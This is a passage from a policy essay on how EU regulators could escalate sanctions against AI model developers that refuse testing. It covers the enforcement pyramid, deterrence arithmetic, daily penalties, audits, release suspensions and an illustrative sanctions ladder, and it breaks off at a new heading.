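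They also point out that the pyramid assumes one regulator sending clear signals to one company. A developer that sells its own products in the EU may hear from the AI Office about its model and from national authorities about other matters. If one regulator offers forgiveness while another escalates, the company may not know how to end the dispute.

Lawyers object that responsive regulation can be unfair. Karen Yeung, whose work Baldwin and Black discuss, argues that it punishes defiance more than harm. A company that does serious damage and apologises may get a light penalty, while one that keeps contesting a trivial rule faces the heaviest sanctions. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, replies that regulators can publish their enforcement policies and practices so that companies know what to expect. This makes the treatment predictable but not necessarily proportionate. A regulator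 could also cap the sanction according to the seriousness of the breach, and let cooperation affect only how quickly the company reaches that cap.

Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, makes a different criticism, that the literature took up the pyramid but neglected the book's central questions about how to govern a capitalist economy. He suggests this happened because officials liked the pyramid's endorsement of their professional discretion, and scholars liked having a practical way to improve regulation without arguing about politics. Braithwaite largely agrees that the pyramid has had too much attention, and now describes flexible listening as more fundamental. This matters for AI because a set of sanctions does not determine which risks the public should accept, or who decides.

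Tit-for-tat may also depend on public support for the law. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, argues that it is most likely to succeed where people think the rule is right, the legislator has the authority to make it, and those found guilty really are to blame. Where law and morality diverge, force may provoke resistance instead of compliance. Gezelius bases this hypothesis on theory and ethnographic studies, and did not measure any loss of support for the law. The worry is still plausible for the EU, because few people have strong moral feelings about a late risk assessment, and an American developer may not accept that the EU has the authority to demand one. Ayres and Braithwaite would reply that this is why the regulator should explain the rule before it threatens anyone.

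In *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, Braithwaite (2014) himself concluded that the "benign big gun" claim fails as a general theory of social action. He considered research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to governments succeeds twice as often as armed struggle. Peaceful movements also did worse when they had a violent wing. If a tougher peak always helped, the option of violence should have made these movements stronger.

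His limits concern violence, and fines and recalls are not violent, so the argument for business regulation still holds. But regulators can no longer assume that a tougher top sanction is always better. *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) raises a similar doubt with an economic model in which companies can stay out of a regulated activity altogether and regulators reward those with a good record. Under these conditions, the heaviest possible sanction may not be the best one. AI developers can also stay out, by not offering a model in a given country.

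### When the steps in the middle are missing

Scott calls a pyramid with a large gap above the warnings a "broken pyramid". Most breaches are too small for the sanctions above the gap, so the company ignores the threat and the warnings lose their force. He thinks a regulator in this position may be worse off than one with no formal sanctions. For comparison, he describes Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007, whose measures rise from advice and warnings through compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payment notices to prosecution.

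The gap in the EU's powers over model providers is higher up, between the fine and a recall. If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, a developer that has absorbed the fine will doubt that a recall is coming, and the Commission will have to choose between reacting too weakly and reacting too strongly. A developer that does not fear what comes after the fine also has less reason to settle during the early dialogue.

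Repeated fines would probably come too late to deter the racing developer that values next year's payoffs at 0.63 of this year's. If each fine takes two years to arrive, the developer values the next round at only about 0.4 of the current one, far below the two thirds required for tit-for-tat to work with the standard payoffs.

Regulators with weak powers have sometimes relied on publicity or bluff. Scott cites British watchdogs such as the prisons inspectorate and the National Audit Office, which could not penalise the public bodies they oversaw and used bad publicity as their top sanction. The sociologist Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors made prosecution sound terrible, although the fines were tiny. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a bluff would last long in a more litigious country like the United States. A large AI developer could also see through it,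 because its lawyers can work out from the statute exactly what the regulator can do.

Ayres and Braithwaite also warn that a regulator using its most severe sanction for the first time may lose in court or give way to political pressure, which would show every other company that the threat was empty. Their solution is for the legislature to add intermediate sanctions. Braithwaite later proposed "networked escalation" for weak states, in which a regulator that cannot escalate alone recruits other organisations to add pressure.

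## The case for heavy penalties at the first serious breach

A regulator that starts with advice gives a defiant developer time to profit from its breach. Supporters of deterrence would rather make the first serious breach unprofitable. In their view, a profit-seeking company complies when the penalty it can expect is larger than its gain from breaking the rule:

*pF* > *g*

Here *p* is the probability that the company pays a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *g* is the gain from the breach.

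Jeremy Bentham made a similar argument in the eighteenth century, but the modern version comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated enforcement as a problem of costs. Catching offenders takes police and courts, while a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. To someone who cares only about the average outcome, a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine is as bad as a certain fine of $100. A government can therefore save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more.

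How high the fine should be depends on its purpose. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, distinguish "absolute" deterrence, which aims to prevent every breach and so requires a penalty greater than the offender's gain, from "optimal" deterrence, which sets the penalty by the harm done. Becker favoured optimal deterrence because some breaches benefit society more than they harm it. The inequality above describes absolute deterrence, which fits a duty that lawmakers want every developer to meet.

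Recent critics argue that regulators and prosecutors have let *pF* fall too low. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, argues that corporate criminal liability in the United States largely fails to deter, because prosecutors defer or drop charges by agreement and companies get generous credit for compliance plans that have failed. In Europe, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) criticises weak enforcement of the DSA in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Grok, an AI chatbot available on the social network X, generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse in late 2025 and early 2026. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed it. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 and still had no outcome in early December. Vergnolle does not call for the maximum fine at the first breach, but like the deterrence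 theorists, she worries that if even this case has no serious consequences, companies will not fear the law in less clear-cut ones.

### A breach that pays even at the maximum fine

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion gains €200 million by launching a model without the required risk assessment. To penalise the developer, the AI Office has to discover the breach, prove it and defend the fine in court. If the chances of success at these stages are 50%, 70% and 70%, the overall chance of a penalty is about 25%.

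If a developer with €20 billion in annual worldwide turnover would gain €200 million from a breach and has a 25% chance of being fined for it, the fine must exceed €800 million to deter the developer. The AI Act caps the fine at 3% of turnover, or €600 million. At that cap, the expected penalty is €150 million, so the developer still gains €50 million on average.

| Chance of a penalty | Fine that cancels a €200 million gain | Share of a €20 billion turnover |
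|---|---|---|
| 50% | €400 million | 2% |
| 33.3% | €600 million | 3% |
| 25% | €800 million | 4% |
| 10% | €2 billion | 10% |
| 1% | €20 billion | 100% |

Delay weakens the fine further. If the fine arrives three years after the breach and the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, €600 million is worth only about €450 million to it at the time of the breach, and deterrence would require a fine of almost €1.1 billion. Article 101 of the AI Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but no lawful fine for this breach alone would dissuade this developer. The Commission could fine it again for refusing a later request, but the developer can avoid that by cooperating once it is caught.

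The cap is probably weakest against young companies. A developer with a turnover of €1 billion risks a fine of at most €30 million, however much it could gain in future business by launching before its rivals.

The AI Office cannot raise the cap on fines, but it can try to raise *p*, the chance of a penalty. If more frequent testing lifted *p* from 25% to 40%, the maximum fine would have an expected cost of €240 million and the breach would no longer be profitable. A regulator whose fines are capped cannot use Becker's method of saving money, which is to detect fewer breaches and impose larger fines.

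### The deterrence trap

Lawmakers could raise the cap on fines, but a company's ability to pay also limits how much a fine can deter it. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) gives the example of a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If the risk of being caught is 8%, the fine has to be $12.5 million to offset the expected gain, which is more than the company can pay. Threatening a larger fine would not add any deterrence, because the company would already be bankrupt. Coffee calls this the "deterrence trap". Courts can threaten a person with prison when a fine would be too large to pay, but they cannot imprison a company.

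The developer in the worked case is not in the trap, because a company with a turnover of €20 billion could probably pay a fine of €800 million. If the chance of a penalty fell to 1%, the necessary fine would equal a year's turnover and the developer would be in the trap. A developer that spends more than it earns would reach the trap at a smaller fine.

Coffee expected low detection rates for most corporate crime, because victims often don't know they have been harmed. He thought price-fixing was an exception, since it involves many companies and any of them may expose it. Safety violations can stay inside one company, and employees can explain them away as matters of judgement. The same is true of a careless evaluation of an AI model.

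Very large fines also hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as shareholders, so Coffee expected judges to hesitate to impose them. One of his remedies is the "equity fine", which a company pays in new shares instead of cash. The fine can then draw on the company's market value as well as its cash, which could matter for a developer with a high valuation and small profits. Coffee (2021) still defends the idea, arguing that someone has to feel the penalty and that cash fines now seem mainly to push share prices up. The AI Act provides only for ordinary fines.

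The inequality also treats a company as a single decision-maker. Coffee describes a manager who sees a 40% chance that the company will be caught breaking the law, but a 50% chance of being dismissed for missing a profit target if it complies. The manager may break the law even though the company would be worse off. At an AI developer, the decision to release a major model probably reaches senior executives, so the company's calculation matters more in that decision. An engineer under pressure to report good test results is in a position more like that of Coffee's manager.

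### Why AI might justify acting sooner

The most serious argument for heavy penalties at the first serious breach is that some harms from AI cannot be undone. A fine cannot bring back people killed in an attack that a model made possible, or retrieve model weights that thousands of people have copied. The harm may also cost far more than the developer can pay. If a release could cause €50 billion of damage and the developer could pay at most €5 billion, the developer has no financial reason to care about the other €45 billion, even if it is certain to be caught. The regulator therefore has to penalise developers for failing to take precautions, before any harm occurs.

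Nobody can recall every copy of a published model, but the likelihood of damage on that scale is a matter of judgement. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) add a legal argument for acting early. They argue that supervision after the event no longer manages risk when AI systems choose their own means to a goal and act without approval. Microsoft funded their work, which deals mostly with companies that use AI, though they want regulation to cover developers too.

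Speed is another reason to impose heavy penalties early. A developer may replace a model within months, while eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) dates one of the Commission's cases against X to December 2023. Replacing a model does not cancel a fine, but it can make a corrective order pointless, and by then the developer has already benefited from the early launch. This mismatch in timing is well documented, but we can only guess whether a faster fine would have changed a developer's decision.

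Deterrence theorists also worry that if a developer skips an assessment and the regulator's first response is only a letter, rivals may conclude that they can skip theirs too. Research on pollution gives some support to this concern.

### What the research on inspections shows

Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced the probability of a violation across the state by 64% in the following year. Carrigan and Harrington cite this and several other studies in which enforcement against one plant improved behaviour at others. This is the best evidence that companies learn from how a regulator treats their competitors, but it does not show that a polite first warning to one company makes others more likely to defy the regulator.

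Wesley Magat and Kip Viscusi found that each inspection of an American mill cut its average discharges by about 20%. Kathryn Harrison later found that compliance was 17 to 29% lower among Canadian mills, whose regulators preferred to negotiate, than among American ones. The mills also differed in size and in the quality of the data they reported, so the gap may not be due only to the regulators' approach. Canadian regulators also rarely punished mills that broke their agreements, so Harrison's study is evidence against persuasion without sanctions rather than against the enforcement pyramid.

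Sarah Stafford's research on hazardous waste is more relevant to large AI developers. Advice from the US Environmental Protection Agency's regional offices reduced violations at sites that produced small amounts of waste, but not at those that produced large amounts. A large developer with its own lawyers and safety researchers probably needs advice less than a small company does.

Other findings fit the inequality poorly. Dorothy Thornton and colleagues surveyed 233 companies and found that employees usually underestimated how often and how severely regulators penalised other firms. If companies don't know *p* or *F*, changing either may have little effect. In an Oregon survey of 450 companies, 38% had made changes after hearing about inspections elsewhere, but only 14% after hearing about penalties. The economist Winston Harrington noted in 1988 that compliance with American pollution rules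 was high even though inspections were infrequent and penalties rare. *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* concludes that companies respond less to legal threats than the classic model predicts.

This research gives more support to real penalties backed by frequent inspection than to very large penalties. Almost all of it concerns North American factories, where an inspector can measure the discharge from a pipe. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure whether a developer has done enough to reduce the risk of a cyberattack. But AI developers watch each other closely, so they probably know more about penalties in their industry than a typical metalworking firm does about penalties in its own.

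### What a heavy first penalty can cost

Experts still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, so the AI Office may punish a developer for choosing a reasonable method that it later considers inadequate. Strict enforcement works best where the law defines misconduct clearly. A heavy first fine is therefore easier to justify for releasing a model with no assessment, or for lying about the results, than for choosing a weaker test. The US Coast Guard makes a similar distinction with oil spills. Its penalties for intentional polluters are on average two to four times as large as those for careless companies.

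Large fines can also discourage honest reporting. The AI Office depends on developers to report serious incidents, and a company that expects severe punishment for doing so has more reason to hide the problem. Suppose lawmakers doubled the cap to 6%, allowing a fine of €1.2 billion in the worked case, but developers hid enough incidents that the chance of a penalty fell from 25% to 12%. The expected penalty would drop from €150 million to €144 million, so the larger fine would deter slightly less than the smaller one.

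One remedy is to punish concealment more heavily than the original mistake. In the Coast Guard programme that Carrigan and Harrington describe, the maximum fine for a spill was $5,000, while failing to disclose one could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in jail. The AI Act, by contrast, sets the same maximum fine for a breach and for misleading the Commission about it. The Commission could still create a similar incentive by greatly reducing fines for developers that promptly report their own failures.

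Companies may appeal even small fines, although large ones give them more reason to. The Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported in September 2026 that the US government would join the effort to overturn the fine. If a company will contest any fine, starting with a low one does little to avoid litigation.

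Braithwaite (2022) argues for "minimally sufficient deterrence", meaning no more punishment than is needed to deter. He rejects maximising corporate punishment because money spent on prosecutions cannot go to detection, warnings and repairing the harm to victims. His principle still allows a heavy first fine where a lighter one would clearly fail, as in the worked case.

### Starting higher for grave or repeated breaches

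Baldwin and Black's advice to start higher up the pyramid in some cases is a compromise between the two sides. Persuasion remains the normal first step, except for grave breaches or developers with a bad record. In his work on targeting, Winston Harrington explains why a record should matter even when fines are capped. The regulator sorts companies into two groups and gives the group with the worse record more inspections and larger fines. Companies in the better group have a reason to stay there, and those in the worse group can leave it by complying. Because a breach can bring closer supervision as well as a fine, companies may comply even when the fine alone is smaller than their gain.

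A regulator could warn an AI developer the first time it submits a document late, but impose a fine near the maximum and more frequent testing the second time it refuses to assess a model. Publishing the criteria for enforcement would also help, because discretion over whom to target gives companies a reason to lobby. In the United States, political factors influenced which paper mills the environmental agency inspected.

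Grave breaches raise a different problem because the regulator may need to act before it can prove its case. Suppose that delaying a model for three months would cost the developer and its customers €400 million, and that releasing it could cause €10 billion of harm. The delay is worth its cost if it has more than a 4% chance of preventing the harm, but no court should uphold a €600 million fine on a 4% suspicion. With an interim measure, the regulator can stop the release now and decide about punishment later. If the regulator turns out to be wrong, the developer has lost some months of sales, a real but limited cost.

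The Commission has been able to make such orders against model providers since 10 August 2026, when its procedural rules took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). An order requires an apparent infringement of the Act, so a dangerous model is not enough by itself. The DSA also allows interim measures, and it is becoming more relevant to AI developers. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's chatbot would face additional duties under that law.

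A recent competition case shows how quickly the European Commission can act. In October 2025, Meta barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. The Commission opened an investigation in December and, on 9 June 2026, ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. In the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Commissioner Teresa Ribera said that waiting for a final decision risked harm that would be "almost impossible to repair". MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the order can last up to three years.

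The order came long before any final decision but almost eight months after the change of policy, which may be too slow for a dangerous model. It was only the second interim order under the EU's 2003 competition regulation, and Meta promised to appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Ordered by EU to Halt WhatsApp Curbs on AI Rivals* (2026). The order also reopened a service to competitors, whereas an order against a model could take a product away from its users.

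The Commission had firmer legal backing against Meta than it would have against a model provider. If Meta disobeys an interim order, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its turnover, plus daily payments, while the AI Act sets no specific penalty for ignoring such an order. To stop a dangerous release, the AI Office would need to prepare much of its case in advance, and lawmakers would need to set a clear penalty for disobeying an order.

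## The case for adding sanctions between the fine and the ban

Whether a regulator begins with advice or a heavy fine, it may end up facing a developer that pays the fine and still refuses to comply. Some reformers think the main fault in the enforcement ladder is the gap between fines and a ban, and they would add intermediate sanctions to fill it.

The argument for sanctions between the fine and the ban is that a one-off fine stops giving a developer a reason to comply once the regulator imposes it. The threat of a €600 million fine gives a developer with a turnover of €20 billion a reason to comply, but after the fine is imposed, the developer owes the money whether it complies or not. If keeping evaluators away from its model is worth even €1 million a day, the developer will go on refusing until it faces a further penalty. A sanction that lasts only as long as the refusal would give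 it a reason to stop.

Smaller sanctions can also be more credible, meaning that the regulator would find them worth carrying out if the developer defied it. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing a model would spare the public an expected €300 million of harm. Banning the model would cost the businesses that use it €2 billion, while holding back the developer's next model would cost them €100 million. The developer can dismiss the threat of a ban, because a ban would do more harm than good, but it should take the threat to its next model seriously.

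### Daily penalties

Uncertain detection badly weakens one-off fines but hardly matters with a daily penalty, because the company is refusing openly. It only has to compare what it earns from a day of refusal with what it pays. For the developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the AI Act's maximum daily penalty is about €2.7 million. If the developer sees a 70% chance that the courts will uphold the penalty, the expected cost is about €1.9 million a day, and it should comply unless refusing is worth more than that.

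The AI Office can impose these payments over AI systems but probably not over a provider's duties for the model itself. In the United States, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would impose daily penalties directly on AI developers. The maximum would be $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The bill would also set up an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the federal government before releasing them. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that the two senators and Senator Andy Kim tried to force a vote on the bill.

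A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so the daily maximum of $250,000 for one violation is less than half of 1% of its daily revenue. The government would have to prove eleven violations at once to match the European rate. The size of the fine therefore depends heavily on how the law counts violations. A developer that withholds one model might have committed a single violation, or one for every test that the board could not run. For a start-up with revenue of $10 million a year, the maximum for one violation would be about nine days' revenue for every day of delay.

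Other American proposals set a minimum daily fine. Warner's earlier bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would charge at least $100,000 for each day an unregistered model stays available. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would charge at least $1 million a day. A year at that minimum comes to $365 million, or 1.8% of a $20 billion revenue, so it is doubtful that the fine would hurt the largest companies, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it as enough to do so. A small developer, however, could go bankrupt over one late filing. Setting the fine as a percentage of turnover avoids both problems.

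A developer can try to evade a daily penalty by complying in part, for instance by giving evaluators a connection so slow that their tests never finish and then arguing that the payments should stop. The European Commission's July regulation guards against this. When the Commission demands access to a model, it can specify a minimum speed and capacity, and the provider must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation. Any daily penalty needs a similarly exact test of when the breach has ended.

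### Binding commitments with an outside audit

A binding commitment replaces a general duty with a specific promise. Under a general duty, the regulator and the developer might argue for years about whether a risk assessment was adequate. If the developer has promised to test each new model for its ability to assist cyberattacks and to submit the results 30 days before release, the regulator need only show that the results did not arrive. An outside auditor can check technical work that the regulator lacks the staff to review.

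The AI Office can use outside auditors and daily payments to enforce commitments about AI systems, but the law provides fewer ways to enforce commitments by model providers. In Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, Article 101 does not expressly list a broken commitment as a ground for a fine. If a provider breaks one, reopening the case may only return both sides to where they were months earlier.

Developers can get around commitments by drafting them vaguely or by finding a friendly auditor. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verifier to check their compliance twice a year. Licensing keeps out the worst auditors, but the developer still chooses one and pays it. When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, it must consider any contract they have had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. This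 is a better safeguard, although a strict reading could exclude many of the few people who can test the most advanced models.

Companies also worry about their secrets. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice warns that compulsory audits could expose trade secrets and private records. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, replies that going without audits is riskier. Hedger's concern is valid when an auditor needs the model's weights, because nobody can undo a leak. The auditor could reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises.

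A regulator cannot force an unwilling developer to promise anything. Commitments therefore work best as a way for the developer to end a harsher sanction.

### Suspending one feature or the next release

A regulator can also order a developer to turn off one function, such as the ability to run code on other people's computers, or to hold back new models while the existing ones stay on sale. Customers keep the products they rely on, while the developer falls behind its rivals. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost the developer and its customers €400 million. This is about €4.4 million a day, well above the maximum daily payment for a developer of this size.

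Turning off a feature makes sense when the breach concerns that feature. If the developer refuses all testing, the regulator does not know which feature is dangerous, so suspending new releases fits the breach better.

The Commission may already have part of this power, because a request under Article 93 to "restrict" a model's availability could cover a single function or version. Its interim power to keep a model off the market presumably also allows it to delay a release.

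Some American proposals go further. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators want the federal government to have that power. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Ted Lieu to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Shutting down a model already in use amounts to a ban, whereas blocking a release doesn't affect existing customers.

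A developer could evade a suspension by selling a new model as an update to an old one. Lawmakers could respond by defining a new release by its measured abilities or the computing power used to train it. A suspension also leaves the developer free to use the model internally, perhaps to speed up its own research. If other companies can still build on the model, they may recreate a feature that the developer has turned off.

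### Exclusion from public contracts

Governments buy a lot of software, and they can refuse to buy from a company that defies its regulator. This refusal leaves private customers unaffected, and the state has to enforce it only against its own departments. Senator Warner's office (2026) announced a bill in July that would bar US federal agencies from buying AI systems capable of generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. That bill sets a standard for products, whereas a sanction for defiance would depend on the company's conduct, so the developer could regain access to contracts by complying.

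The AI Act contains no such sanction. EU procurement law does let public buyers exclude a company for grave professional misconduct and readmit it once it shows that it has reformed. It isn't clear whether refusing to let the AI Office test a model would count as such misconduct, and thousands of separate buyers might decide differently.

Excluding a developer from public contracts puts more pressure on it the more it sells to the state. If a developer earns €4 billion a year in the EU and 5% of it comes from public bodies, a complete exclusion costs it €200 million a year, about a fifth of the maximum daily payments over the same period. The developer can also sell through a reseller, or inside another company's office software, unless the exclusion also covers other products that use the model. A health service that has built its records system around the model may ask for an exemption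 and will probably get it.

### Orders to the firms that a developer depends on

Ofcom thinks there are gaps in Britain's business disruption measures, the court orders that cut off an online service from firms it relies on. In a letter of 6 October to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Ofcom's head of online safety suggested five ways to strengthen these orders (Griffiths, 2026).

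Most of the fines that Ofcom has imposed under the Act are unpaid. Ofcom cannot get a disruption order merely because a company has not paid. If the company has since introduced proper age checks or blocked British users, the breach is over and only the debt remains. Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom cut off the company's British income, or block the service, for failure to pay alone. It would be unusually clear when to impose and lift these measures, because they would depend on whether the company had paid. But the threat would put little pressure on a company that has already left the British market and does not want to return. A court would also need to consider whether a small debt justifies blocking a service that many people use lawfully.

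Ofcom would also like pre-emptive court orders. It can start the court process only while a breach continues, so a service can escape by geo-blocking the UK or going offline, then return later. A pre-emptive order would cover that return. To be fair to companies that leave for good, the court would need some evidence that the service was likely to come back.

Interim orders are also difficult to get. Ofcom must show that the provider is probably breaking an enforceable requirement, and that the risk and severity of the harm make it wrong to wait for the investigation to end. In practice, this takes about as much evidence as a full order. Griffiths would lower the threshold by letting Ofcom apply in urgent cases where it has grounds to suspect a breach and there is a risk of serious harm to the public interest.

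The remaining two proposals are meant to save time. Parliament could state expressly that courts may grant "dynamic" orders, which Ofcom can extend to mirror sites (copies of a blocked site at a new address) without returning to court. Even with these changes, the courts would remain in charge and the process would be slow, so Parliament could also let Ofcom itself require urgent interim action from a provider. Griffiths adds that this power would need limits and safeguards.

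The body that would gain these powers suggested them to a parliamentary committee, and its suggestions concern online services. The proposals on unpaid fines and urgent action could be adapted fairly easily to a law on AI models. Dynamic orders would work badly in such a law, because an order that extended to every copy of a published model would affect the sites that host it and researchers who use it lawfully.

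The effect of a disruption order on a model developer depends on who receives it. An app store can stop new downloads, and a payment firm can stop new subscriptions. An order to advertisers matters only if the developer sells advertising. A cloud company could stop the model from running, which would affect every customer and come close to a ban. A court could start with orders that affect only new customers.

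Developers have ways around all of these orders. They can send business customers to a website instead of an app store and ask them to pay by bank transfer. Those that own data centres can do without a cloud company. Some large cloud companies also own shares in AI developers, so they have a reason to fight the order.

### A named manager

Responsibility in a large company can be spread so widely that no individual expects to suffer for a breach. Under individual accountability, the law would require a developer to name a senior manager who signs the risk assessment and answers the regulator's requests. The regulator could fine that person or bar them from the role. This would change the incentives of the manager Coffee describes, who breaks the law because missing a profit target is the greater danger to their career.

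*Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) gives another reason, arguing that repeated failure often results from incompetence. If the manager of a nuclear plant lacks the engineering knowledge to run it safely, neither persuasion nor fines will help, so the regulator should have that manager removed. An AI developer might similarly have put someone in charge of safety who does not understand the tests.

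Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the people legally authorised to represent a provider must supply the information or access that the Commission requests, but the fine for refusing falls on the company rather than on them.

A developer could evade personal liability by naming a junior employee, promising to pay that person's fines or choosing someone who never travels to the EU. The law could forbid the company to reimburse fines and require that the named manager have the power to stop a release. Even then, good candidates may turn the job down, and those who accept may spend their time on paperwork to protect themselves.

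### Recruiting other bodies

Most of these sanctions require new legislation, but networked escalation relies instead on the regulator recruiting allies. Peter Drahos, Braithwaite's co-author on global business regulation, suggested the idea. Braithwaite developed it for poorer countries, whose regulators often cannot afford a long fight with a multinational company.

The regulator first relies on the company to regulate itself. If that fails, the regulator brings in two partners, such as a professional body and a campaign group. If their pressure fails too, it recruits two more, and so on. Campaigners can do the same. A local human rights group might first publicly name an offender, then enlist Human Rights Watch and a foreign embassy, and later United Nations agencies and investigative journalists.

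The EU's powers over model providers have gaps that customers and national authorities could partly fill. If a developer refused to let the AI Office test its model, the Office could inform the companies that build on the model and the national authorities that supervise their products. Large customers might then insist on an independent evaluation before renewing their contracts. A hospital group that threatens to leave could worry a developer more than another letter from the Office would, if the group has another model to switch to.

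Regulators can also enlist insiders as allies. American law lets a whistleblower sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered. These suits recovered more than $12 billion between the law's reform in 1986 and the time Braithwaite wrote. Rewarding AI employees who reveal suppressed test results could help regulators find hidden breaches, but it would add little against a developer that openly refuses to comply.

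Theory and examples support networked escalation, but there is no test of whether adding partners makes companies comply. Braithwaite notes that only well-connected bodies can organise such a network, and that nobody may be able to restrain it if all its powerful members want the same thing. The company can also recruit allies.

Another danger of informal pressure is that if a payment firm drops a developer after a quiet call from a regulator, the developer has no order to challenge in court. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing its requests and seeking a court order whenever it wants a firm to stop serving the developer.

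### One possible ladder

The ladder below is illustrative, and no regulator has adopted it. It assumes that a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion sells a general-purpose model in the EU and refuses to let the AI Office test it. Day 0 is the date of the binding decision that requires the developer to give access.

| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Who decides | Way back down | Available now against a model provider? |
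|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Binding access decision | Talks fail | Day 15 | Commission | Give access | Yes |
| 2. Fine of up to €600 million | Deadline missed | At least 21 days to reply; decision by day 60; access due by day 75 | Commission | Lower fine if access comes before the decision | Yes |
| 3. Daily payments of about €2.7 million | No access by day 75 | Day 135 | Commission | Payments stop when access works | No |
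| 4. Suspension of new releases | 60 days of payments | Day 195 | Commission | Releases resume when access works | In part: a request backed by a fine, or an urgent interim order |
| 5. No new public contracts; no new customers through app stores or payment firms | 120 days of payments | Day 294 | Public buyers for contracts; a court for the other orders | Orders end when access works | No such power in the AI Act |
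| 6. Market exclusion | 219 days of payments | Review every three months | Commission | Sales resume when access works | In part: a request backed by a fine, or an urgent interim order |

The daily payments continue through steps 4 and 5. They total about €164 million on day 135 and €329 million on day 195. On day 294, after 219 days of payments, they reach €600 million, the same as the maximum fine. By then the developer would owe up to €1.2 billion and have lost at least three months of new releases. If the Commission had set the original fine at only €100 million, the payments would exceed it after 37 days.

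At any step, the developer could offer a commitment instead, such as letting the evaluators work on its premises. The Commission could accept if the evaluators could still run every test they needed. An offer to test only models the developer selects would not meet that condition.

The Commission need not always take the steps in this sequence. It could go straight to an interim order in an emergency, or start with a heavier step if the developer had refused access before.

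Current law gives the Commission the first two steps in full, the fourth and sixth in part, and the third and fifth not at all. The simplest improvement would be to extend daily penalty payments to model providers, because lawmakers could copy the provisions that already cover AI systems. Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers, but an accident might prompt lawmakers to act sooner. Braithwaite and Drahos (1999) observed that regulation often tightens after disasters such as the one caused by the drug thalidomide, and advised campaigners to keep a variety of reform plans ready.

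### Objections to the added steps

Some of these sanctions burden firms that have done nothing wrong. A payment firm has to identify the developer's accounts, refuse business and answer angry customers, and it may be sued for breach of contract. The order should protect it from such claims and make the developer cover its costs. The AI Act provides a partial precedent by letting the AI Office recover its own enforcement costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules. Daily payments and suspended releases burden outsiders less, so they come earlier in the illustrated ladder.

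Due process is a more serious problem for the faster sanctions. Under Ofcom's proposed threshold, a court could issue an interim order on grounds for suspicion, so some orders could hit companies that had complied with the law. The Commission can also issue an interim order on a model before opening proceedings, but the company can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. A developer could therefore lose access to the European market before seeing the evidence. Such orders would be easier to defend if they expired quickly and the company got a hearing within days.

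Daily payments can also penalise a company for going to court. A developer that honestly believes the access decision is unlawful could owe hundreds of millions of euros by the time the judges rule. One remedy is to let the payments accrue but collect them only after the judgment, and to allow the court to cancel them. This protects the right to appeal while still discouraging delay, although a developer that expects to win would have less reason to comply early.

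The last objection is that a longer ladder gives a developer more time. The illustrated version takes almost ten months to reach exclusion, and a model may be obsolete by then. If the racing developer described earlier values next year's payoffs at 0.63 of today's, then on day 0 it values a euro it will lose on day 75 at about 91 cents, and one it will lose on day 294 at about 69 cents. This is a good reason to start the daily payments early. The first decision could also set out the whole timetable, with each later step taking effect on its date unless the developer complied or a court suspended it. The Commission would act faster but lose some flexibility, and it would need the evidence for the later steps much earlier.

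## The case against foreign regulators escalating at all

A regulator that uses persuasion, intermediate sanctions or heavy fines assumes that it has authority over the company. Many American lawyers, politicians and campaigners deny that a regulator has such authority over a company in another country. They mainly have online platforms in mind, but some extend the argument to AI developers.

### Blocking a service without fining its owner

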